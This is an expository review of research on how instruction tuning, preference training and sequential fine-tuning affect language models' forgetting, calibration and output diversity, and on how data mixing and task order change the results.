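Nine of the 18 instruct models had lower few-shot scores than their base models, and the other nine had higher scores. The largest drops were in Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same, but one instruct version scored lower than its base model and the other scored higher. Whether instruction tuning lowers few-shot performance therefore seems to depend on the post-training recipe.

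Every model got its best few-shot score with tuning strength reduced to some degree. For 17 of the 18, a mixture of the base and instruct models beat both, and for 15 it beat the better of the two by more than half a point. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, which scored best at λ = 0, the base model. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same benchmark they used to report the gain, so the smallest improvements may partly come from picking the highest of nine scores.

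Users can avoid the full loss of instruction following shown in the table by adjusting λ. With λ at 5/8, Llama 2 70B recovered about 3.6 of the 3.9 points it had lost on few-shot tasks, while its win rate fell by no more than 1% of its original value. At the same λ, the few-shot score of Llama 3 70B rose by 4.9% in relative terms, and its win rate stayed within the same limit. Smaller models usually lost a larger share of their win rate.

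Many of these datasets require a short, exact answer, so an instruct model that adds a friendly explanation can lose points without losing any knowledge. Tuning may also lower scores by changing how models use their prompts. Ren and Wang found that most instruct models benefited less than base models from repeated words, and instruct models might also learn less from worked examples. İrsoy and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

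Partial adaptation is also the simplest form of model merging, which combines the weights of separate models. Harmon and colleagues had less success with merging. They merged Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with the Qwen2.5 base model, and two reasoning models, OpenThinker 7B and OpenThinker3 7B, with Qwen2.5 Instruct. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, adding even a small share of the earlier model's weights reduced performance. Some OpenThinker3 mixtures repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Merging improved OpenThinker slightly overall, but moderate forgetting remained.

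They conclude that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. They suggest that the weights may have moved too far apart for averaging to work, and note that earlier studies often merged eight or more models instead of two. Their result doesn't contradict the few-shot gains from partial adaptation, since none of their merges combined a base model with its own instruct version.

### Calibration

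A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

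According to the overview *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves accuracy. The overview attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because instruct models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user.

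*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on written answers to factual questions, taking a model's confidence to be the average probability of the tokens in its answer. For OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.163 after instruction tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning, so most of the final model's error was already present after instruction tuning.

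Each base model also scored the answers of its instruct version. Using the base model's probabilities as the measure of confidence reduced the error on TriviaQA from 0.212 to 0.027 for OLMo 2 7B, from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B. Base models were less reliable on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, where errors of 0.23 to 0.32 remained.

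Some of the base model's calibration may survive inside the tuned model. Tan and colleagues trained a single linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's state for the same text, then applied the base model's output layer. They didn't use information about which answers were correct. This reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.058 for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, and from 0.212 to 0.031 for the final version.

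A wordy answer can look confident when confidence is measured by average token probability, because many of its words are predictable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping answers to about three tokens at every training stage of Tülu 3 8B. Instruction tuning roughly quadrupled the share of questions with a confident wrong answer, from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16%. DPO then raised it to 2.79%, a smaller relative increase but a larger absolute one.

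Supervised tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same data with supervised tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. Calibration error was 0.034 after supervised tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. However, the training data covered all seven test tasks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so it prepared the model for the test much more directly than general instruction data would. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised tuning can repair calibration, but not that ordinary instruction tuning of a base model preserves it.

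Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it in words, and the answer can differ from the confidence implied by its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of tuned models was better calibrated than their probabilities. Tan and colleagues found the opposite in OLMo 2 7B after instruction tuning, with a calibration error of 0.300 for stated confidence and 0.163 for probabilities. In the final model, they found almost no difference between the two.

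For reasoning models, it matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it wrote out its reasoning. After it had done so, its confidence was more useful for picking out correct answers than the confidence of models trained with supervised tuning or distillation.

### Output diversity

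Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including maths, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They had each checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times, removed any written reasoning, and used an embedding model to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

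The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Model line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

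Instruction tuning caused the largest drop in diversity in both lines that used it. The Instruct line starts from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, so its figure of −38 means that its own round of instruction tuning increased diversity. The Think data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, while the Instruct data comes from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters as well as the training method.

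The answers became more similar in meaning but not necessarily in wording. On story prompts, the Think line's scores rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for variety of wording but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for variety of meaning. Removing the reasoning step when the model answers didn't restore the lost variety, and it made the model less accurate.

Less diversity can be a good thing if the missing answers were wrong. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. About 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, between 57% and 64% on maths, and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, under 10% remained, so the loss of wrong answers explained nearly all of the drop.

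The narrowing reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question several times. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of problems right on a single attempt, and taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points. The final Think model got 93% right on a single attempt, and voting added only 0.4 points. For every model tested, at least one of the 16 answers was correct on 94% to 97% of problems, so post-training mainly made the model give the correct answer more reliably.

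In creative writing, a language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories were about 63% less diverse. The Think line lost even more diversity on questions about contested values, where a narrower range of answers could leave out legitimate views. The diversity measure doesn't show which views disappeared.

### Why finished models can't identify causes

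The effect of a tuning stage depends on what came before it, even when developers publish a checkpoint for every stage. In the Olmo 3 study, DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. The Instruct preference data might have been more harmful to diversity, but the Think line also had much less diversity left to lose. Applying both sets of preference data to the same starting checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

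Comparisons between model sizes have a similar weakness. Developers can use different data, learning rates or numbers of training steps for each size, so a trend from 3 to 32 billion parameters may partly reflect those choices. For instance, Qwen2.5's forgetting on the knowledge group jumps at 14 billion parameters, which could be due to that model's training recipe, its size or the small number of tasks in the group.

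A newly wrong answer also doesn't show what happened to the knowledge behind it. Tuning may have removed the fact, made it harder to retrieve with that prompt, or changed the answer's format so that the scoring program missed a correct answer. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that much of the backward transfer probably comes from better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

Restoring a skill by mixing base weights into an instruct model doesn't show whether the skill survived tuning, because the base weights could have supplied it. The linear map for calibration gives somewhat better evidence of survival, since it takes the tuned model's internal state as input. However, it is trained using the base model as a guide and relies on the base model's output layer.

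## Experiments that tune on one task after another

Researchers can control more of these factors by running every training stage themselves. In the standard design, they tune a model on data from one task, then continue from the same weights with data from only the next task, and so on through the sequence. After each stage, they test the model on the tasks it has already learned, to measure how well new skills last, and on general benchmarks absent from the training data, to measure damage to skills it had before tuning.

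Many of these experiments start with a chat model instead of a base model. Their results apply most directly to adapting a finished model to several tasks in turn, and less directly to the effect of instruction tuning on a base model.

### Five writing tasks in one order

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran an early large experiment of this kind. (Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones.) They tuned nine models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks, always in the same order: simplifying a text, replying in an emotional conversation, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining the relationship between two sentences, and writing a headline that meets a constraint. They went through the 100,000 training examples three times.

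The general tests covered knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (six datasets, mostly on common sense) and reading comprehension (questions from English exams). The table gives accuracy before the first task and after the fifth. BLOOMZ is an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, and Alpaca is LLaMA 7B tuned on 52,000 general instructions.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
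| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 56.2 → 47.0 | 48.3 → 31.4 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 29.4 → 24.8 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

Luo and colleagues measure forgetting as a relative drop, averaged over all five checkpoints:

F = (1/5) Σₘ (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀

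where R₀ is the starting score and Rₘ the score after task m. Because the average includes the early checkpoints, it understates the final loss when a skill declines gradually. For reading comprehension in the largest BLOOMZ, the formula gives 27%, but the score at the end of the sequence was 32% below its starting value.

By this measure, forgetting on MMLU rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% in the smallest BLOOMZ to 18.4% in the largest, and Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models forget more. However, all the BLOOMZ models ended at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The smallest had started only two points above that, so its score had little room to fall. The trend shows that larger models began with more measurable knowledge. It doesn't show that their knowledge was more fragile, so it doesn't contradict Harmon and colleagues, who found less overall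 forgetting in larger Qwen2.5 models.

Alpaca kept far more of its performance than LLaMA on all three tests, which suggests that general instruction tuning protects a model during later, narrower tuning. Much of LLaMA's loss came during the first task. BLOOMZ, however, lost nearly all the benefit of its instruction tuning. It led BLOOM by 4 to 11 points at the start, but by no more than 1.5 points at the end. The two results could differ because Alpaca learned from varied requests and BLOOMZ from a collection of language datasets. Adding 10,000 of Alpaca's examples to the task data also reduced LLaMA's losses.

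On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, the largest BLOOMZ gave the stereotyped version a higher probability 65.8% of the time before tuning on the sequence of tasks and 60.6% after it. Luo and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias, but the rate would also move towards 50% if the model had simply become worse at judging sentences.

### Knowledge and instructions

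*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts each test question in two forms to separate lost knowledge from a failure to follow the prompt's instructions. In the knowledge form, the model continues a statement, such as one about the capital of Japan that should continue with "Tokyo". In the instruction form, the prompt lists several cities and asks for the label of the right one. The model is scored as correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives, so extra text in a reply can't lower the score.

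Researchers tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on six tasks from TRACE, a benchmark for sequential tuning. In order, the tasks were judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, classifying statements about monetary policy, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and solving maths problems. After all six, average accuracy on the general benchmarks was 10.24 points lower in the instruction form but 1.93 points higher in the knowledge form.

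Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly lost the ability to follow instructions. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because its two forms closely resemble the multiple-choice and cloze tests that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared. A model could lose the ability to match answers to labels and still follow other instructions, such as a word limit.

### Instruction vectors and function vectors

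To look for the cause inside the model, Jiang and colleagues calculated an "instruction vector" for each task, using a method that other researchers had developed under the name "function vector":

1. Give the model prompts with several worked examples of the task, and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually gets the next question wrong.
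3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Find the ten heads with the largest effect across a range of tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The resulting vector acts as a compact signal for the task. Adding such a vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on one version of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. With a prompt that already worked well, removing the vector cut accuracy from 52% to zero.

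In a follow-up, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, split the model's prediction into two parts. In simplified form,

P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) · P(y | x, θ)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and θ the task. The factor P(θ | x) describes how strongly the prompt activates each task, and P(y | x, θ) describes how well the model does that task once it is active. Suppose the right task is active 90% of the time, the model then answers correctly 80% of the time, and it always fails when another task is active. Its accuracy is 72%. If tuning lowers the first figure to 50%, accuracy falls to 40%, even though the skill itself hasn't changed.

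The researchers tuned four chat models with LoRA on sequences of five tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, making ten passes through about 1,000 examples per task. One sequence contained only sentiment classification tasks, and another only summarisation tasks. A third mixed classification and generation, with tasks such as filling in a missing number, judging film reviews and summarising news. They tested general abilities with HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, open-ended requests from Alpaca, and a task that requires counting the objects in a list.

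The table shows how much the average score on these tests changed after each sequence. Each cell gives the zero-shot change first, then the change with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Sentiment | Summarisation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −4.5 / −19.6 | −3.3 / −9.5 | −3.4 / −12.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.4 / −4.9 | −5.1 / −12.2 | +4.7 / −4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | −5.2 / −8.6 | −10.7 / −16.3 | −10.2 / −12.8 |
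| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.7 / −5.9 | −5.2 / −12.7 | −1.2 / −8.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring written text cause more forgetting than classification. This holds for three of the models, but Llama 2 7B lost more after the sentiment tasks. A second classification sequence, with more varied questions, had almost no effect on Llama 3's zero-shot average and raised Mistral's by 10 points. The type of output therefore predicts forgetting only roughly at best.

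The same training can improve a skill in one model and weaken it in another. After the summarisation sequence, the object-counting score rose from 27.1 to 39.7 in Llama 2 7B and fell from 40.0 to 29.4 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2, the score dropped to about two thirds of its original value after the second task, then rose above where it started.

Some of these changes may come from the style of the answers. The scoring method, ROUGE-L, gives a low score to a correct number inside a long sentence. Before any tuning, Mistral scored only 5.0 on object counting without examples but 37.9 with worked examples, so it could already count. After a varied sequence of text-writing tasks, its score without examples was 52.1. The tests also had only 190 questions each, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The opposite results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are probably too large to be due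 to chance, but many of the smaller changes in the table may be.

Every model lost more accuracy on few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, than on prompts without examples. After tuning on the sentiment sequence, Llama 2 7B scored 47% on HellaSwag with no examples and 24% with five, which is about chance level. Few-shot prompts are therefore an unreliable test of whether a skill has survived narrow tuning.

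The function vectors for the general tests usually moved away from their original directions as scores fell, and they moved back when scores recovered. For HellaSwag during the summarisation sequence, the similarity between the current and original vectors accounted for 87% of the variation in the zero-shot score. Object counting, where the score often rose, showed no clear relationship.

Jiang and colleagues also added a test's original function vector to the tuned model's activations, which raised its HellaSwag score by an average of 7.3 points in one sequence. In another test, subtracting the vector of the most recent training task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. The subtraction is the stronger evidence because it adds nothing from the original model. Both gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers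 tried five layers and reported the best result, and neither shows that all the lost performance could be recovered.

### Swapping two tasks

The simplest way to test whether task order matters is to train a model on the same two tasks in both orders. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this with the base Llama 2 7B model in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They paired three question-answering tasks, which they call capability tasks, with three safety tasks. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. BBQ tests whether the model relies on stereotypes to answer questions, and SaFeRDialogues trains it to respond gracefully when criticized for an unsafe remark. Each stage lasted 100 training steps, and the results are averages of three runs.

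The last two columns show how many percentage points a task lost when the other task came after it.

| Capability task | Safety task | Capability loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (easy) | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC (easy) | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC (easy) | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
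| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

Safety scores fell more than capability scores in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. The difference is partly due to starting scores, as the model reached 91% on ToxiGen but only 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. When ToxiGen came first, the model lost 92% of its advantage over guessing on that task, compared with 84% for CommonsenseQA 2.0.

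The largest losses also seem to have more to do with conflicting answer habits than with safety. In about half of BBQ's questions, the text doesn't contain enough information, and the right choice is an option such as "Can't answer". ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, so training on them may teach a model to always choose one. A model that did this but still got the other half of BBQ right would score about 50%. The BBQ scores were 55% after training on ARC and 51% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues also report that the model generally did much worse on the ambiguous questions than on the others.

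Their results often contradict their suggestion that a shared question format helps a model keep what it learned first. BBQ scores fell most after tuning on the two tasks that also require a lettered answer, and ToxiGen scores fell most after tuning on the task that also requires a choice between two labels. SaFeRDialogues, the only task with free-form replies, lost little in any pair, although a separate classifier scored the replies and passed almost all of them.

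Ung and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but only a little at a wide one. They estimated the sharpness after each first task and found that it explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. ToxiGen and BBQ had the sharpest minima. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six tasks, but a related result fits it. A higher learning rate for the second task, which usually moves the weights further, caused more forgetting of the first.

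Forgetting also differed between demographic groups. On ToxiGen, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after all three capability tasks. In the most uneven case, accuracy for the worst-affected group fell 10 points more than the average. A third round of training with 5% of the original safety data restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Longer sequences in different orders

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, compared three orders for tuning LLaMA 7B on 16 categories of tasks, one category at a time. The categories contained 765 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. To rank the categories by difficulty, the researchers trained a separate model on each one and compared the scores. The "curriculum" order ran from the highest-scoring category to the lowest, beginning with classification and ending with text generation, summarisation and maths. The other two orders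 were the reverse of this one and a random one.

After each stage, they expressed the score on every earlier category as a percentage of its separate model's score. The table shows these percentages averaged over the whole sequence.

| Training data | Reverse | Random | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current category only | 73.8 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
| With selected earlier examples | 90.5 | 94.4 | 96.2 |

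Going from easy to hard tasks worked best, with or without replaying earlier examples. Replaying some of them cut the gap between the best and worst orders from 13.8 points to 5.7.

Part of this advantage may come from how the measure works. Suppose every category loses 10 points. A category that started at 90 keeps 89% of its score, but one that started at 30 keeps only 67%. The curriculum puts high-scoring categories first, so they make up most of the earlier categories in the average. The reverse order puts low-scoring categories first, so it would look worse even if the absolute losses were equal. Difficulty here also means a low ROUGE-L score, which summaries can get because there are many good ways to write one.

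Wang and colleagues also read a sample of 200 worsened answers from each earlier category in the curriculum run without replay. In most categories, the majority were still the kind of answer the instruction asked for, but of lower quality. In five categories, most were unrelated to the instruction, including over 80% of those for code, reading comprehension and program execution (carrying out exact operations on the input). Failure to follow the instruction therefore explains much of the forgetting in some categories, but can't fully explain it in others.

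In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on maths, medical questions and code in all six possible orders. No other experiment here covers every order. Their method, which is unrelated to the benchmark also called TRACE, first tunes the model briefly on each task to find the 5% of parameters that matter most for it, then updates only those when training on that task.

| Order | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Medicine (MedQA) | Average |
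|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, code, maths | 63.8 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| Code, medicine, maths | 61.1 | 53.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Maths, medicine, code | 58.0 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Maths, code, medicine | 47.4 | 52.4 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Medicine, maths, code | 46.9 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Code, maths, medicine | 49.3 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 53.0 |

The six averages range from 53.04 to 62.27, with a mean of 56.54. Han and colleagues describe the method as robust to order, but a nine-point difference between the best and worst orders would matter to most developers. The two best sequences end with maths, mainly because the maths score was highest when that task came last. The medicine score hardly depended on when medicine was trained, and the best code score came when maths followed code. Training on the most important task last is therefore not a general rule, even for these three tasks. HumanEval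 has only 164 problems, so some of the variation in the code scores may be chance.

The training method made more difference than the order. On the sequence of maths, medicine and code, ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 27.5, sequential LoRA 46.3, and Han and colleagues' new method 58.1. Full fine-tuning on all three datasets at once averaged only 36.3. That run had no sequence, so order can't explain most of full fine-tuning's poor result. Han and colleagues tested the six orders only with their own method, which is designed to resist forgetting, so order could have a larger effect on ordinary tuning.

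### Losses that reverse during a later task

Luo and colleagues saw a mostly steady decline, but a skill can also recover without further training on it. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it in stages to identify birds, count objects, answer medical questions, read text in photographs and tell the time from clocks. After each stage, they tested it on eight other benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents and science.

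In the main sequence, accuracy on the eight benchmarks dropped sharply after the counting stage. It partly recovered during the next stage, even though that stage trained the model on medical questions and used no data from the benchmarks. But across three task orders, full fine-tuning still left the benchmark average 27.4 points below its original 76.4.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on counting had made the model too likely to produce numbers. They tested this by asking it to describe ordinary images and recording the highest probability it gave to any number word or digit at each position. This probability rose during training on counting and correlated strongly with the loss on the other benchmarks across methods and training steps (a rank correlation of 0.84). In one case, the tuned model described an image by stating how many photos were in it. It could apparently still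 recognise the contents but had learned from the training answers to respond with numbers, a habit that a later task with different answers could weaken.

The experiment doesn't show that every loss is of this kind, because counting has an unusually narrow set of answers and the probe was designed to detect that habit. Still, a score taken right after one narrow task can exaggerate the lasting damage, so sequential studies need to test at every stage.

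### A trace of training order

The order of training can also affect a model in ways that accuracy scores don't show. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless string so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each.

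They then asked a new type of question about every person and averaged the model's activations for each group. Along one direction in the activations, the six averages lay in the exact order in which the model had trained on the groups. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on people not used to fit it. When the model trained on all six groups mixed from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

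The direction seems to reflect how recently the model trained on a fact, since repeating an old group moved that group to the recent end. Training for longer on one group also moved it that way, so the direction doesn't reflect timing alone. The trace persisted after 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, when the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in small Qwen2.5 models and, with LoRA, in Llama 3.1 8B.

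So shuffling old and new data together at the end of a sequence doesn't produce quite the same model as shuffling it from the beginning, even if both models answer the questions equally well. The experiment didn't test whether the trace affects behaviour, for instance by making a model prefer the newer of two conflicting facts. But after extra tuning, the model could state which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy, so the information is available for it to use.

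### Why the losses are larger than in released models

Harmon and colleagues found that released instruct models lost correct answers on roughly 7% to 11% of questions and gained at least as many on others. In experiments that tune on one task after another, losses of 10 to 20 points are common and gains are rarer. The measures differ, but several features of the sequential experiments make larger losses likely.

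The most important difference from ordinary instruction tuning is probably that the data in each stage is narrow. A stage may contain only headlines, only sentiment labels or only counts, so training rewards the model for giving that kind of answer to everything. Ordinary instruction data mixes many kinds of request, and the model has to use the prompt to tell them apart. Sequential experiments also leave out the earlier data by design, so nothing corrects a new habit when it interferes with an old skill. Developers usually mix their datasets within a stage, and Luo and colleagues' result with Alpaca's examples suggests that even a modest amount of general data helps.

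Strict output formats add to the apparent loss. A model that has just learned to write summaries may do badly on a test that requires a single letter, and one that has learned to answer with a letter may never choose "Can't answer". These failures matter to a user who needs the missing kind of answer, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

Most of the models are also small and fairly old. Llama 2 13B held up better than the 7B version on the sentiment and mixed sequences, but not on summarisation, so the evidence that size helps is limited. Selection may matter too, because developers test many training recipes and usually release the model that does best on their benchmarks, while a study of forgetting includes the models that got worse in its results.

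## Experiments on mixing, staging and ordering the data

A developer who has all the data from the start can shuffle everything together, train on one dataset after another, or combine the two.

### Mathematics, code and chat

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, using three datasets: maths problems with worked solutions, programming requests from Code Alpaca, and about 86,000 chatbot conversations from ShareGPT. They tuned base LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, with three passes through the data. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

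| Training data and order | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 49.10 | 6.71 | 2.53 |
| Code only | 4.51 | 18.40 | 4.30 |
| Chat only | 11.10 | 10.42 | 5.88 |
| All three mixed | 47.53 | 14.63 | 5.76 |
| Code, then maths, then chat | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 |
| Code and maths mixed, then chat | 32.60 | 15.24 | 6.02 |
| Two-stage mix | 41.92 | 17.68 | 6.08 |

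Training on all the datasets mixed together kept nearly all of the maths specialist's score and most of the chat specialist's. Training on them one after another lowered the maths score by more than a third. The model retained more of its coding ability, even though it trained on code first, probably because the last stage used ShareGPT, which contains many conversations about programming.

The two-stage mix, which Dong and colleagues call Dual-stage Mixed Fine-tuning (DMT), is a form of replay. The first stage uses all the code and maths data. The second uses all the chat data plus a small fraction of the code and maths data, here 1/256. This addition raised the maths score from 32.60 to 41.92 without lowering the chat score.

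DMT still scored 5.6 points lower than full mixing on maths, and its lead on code was only five HumanEval problems. The case for DMT is stronger at 33 billion parameters, where it almost matched mixing on maths (56.36 against 56.69) and did better on code (25.0 against 18.9) and chat (6.73 against 6.07).

As Dong and colleagues increased the fraction of specialist data they replayed from 1/256 to 1/4, specialist scores rose and chat scores fell. A developer can therefore choose the fraction according to which skill matters more. Because they compared the fractions on the same three tests, the results for 1/256 may slightly overstate its performance.

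Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning*, using similar data on two LLaMA models and three BLOOMZ models. Averaged over the three tests, DMT scored slightly lower than random mixing on LLaMA (36.3 versus 36.5) and slightly higher on BLOOMZ (19.0 versus 18.3).

The scores on individual skills are more consistent than the averages. In all eight comparisons of these methods across the two studies, mixing gave the best maths score, DMT came second and tuning on the datasets in turn came last, but DMT always beat mixing on chat. Whether DMT is better than mixing overall therefore depends on how much weight the average gives to each skill.

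The size of the loss varied much more. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, training LLaMA 7B on one dataset after another lowered its maths score by 16 points compared with mixing the datasets. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the difference was less than 3 points. Li and colleagues used the original GSM8K training set instead of the version with extra solutions, and even their model trained only on maths scored 35.6, so the score had less room to fall.

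### How much of each kind of data

Dong and colleagues also tuned models on varying amounts of each dataset, from 1/256 to all of it. Maths scores kept rising with more data. Chat scores rose quickly up to roughly 1,000 examples and slowly after that, which agrees with the LIMA result. Code scores were irregular in the two smaller models but rose steadily in the largest.

With 1/256 of each dataset, mixed training generally beat training on a single dataset. The two approaches were about equal with between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. With all the data, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on all three skills after mixed training than after training on each skill's dataset alone.

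To test whether the ratio between kinds of data matters, the researchers kept all the data of one kind and varied the amount of another. Maths and chat scores hardly changed, while code scores fluctuated. They conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio. But adding chat data to a fixed amount of maths data changes both the ratio and the total, so this design can't separate their effects.

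Overlap between datasets may explain why code behaved differently. ShareGPT also contains programming conversations, but their format differs from Code Alpaca's, and the model has to fit both. When Dong and colleagues removed ShareGPT's code and maths conversations, leaving 63,000, the conflict at full data size shrank, and mixing small datasets still helped.

### Easy first or hard first

Curriculum learning means ordering examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it by using the same 20,000 maths problems in every run and changing only their order. They tuned three base models and tested each on 512 problems from each of five benchmarks. In the table, difficulty means the number of reasoning steps in the solution.

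| Model | GSM8K: random | Easy first | Hard first | MATH: random | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Hard first was the best order for all three models on GSM8K. On the more difficult MATH problems, easy first was best for two models and random order was best for the third. With 512 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so many of these differences could be due to chance, though Llama's 8.4-point gain on GSM8K probably isn't.

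The better order also depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Across the three models and five tests, training on hard examples first gave better results in 9 of 15 comparisons when difficulty was measured by the number of reasoning steps. When it was measured by how poorly the model predicted the text, training on easy examples first gave better results in 11 of 15.

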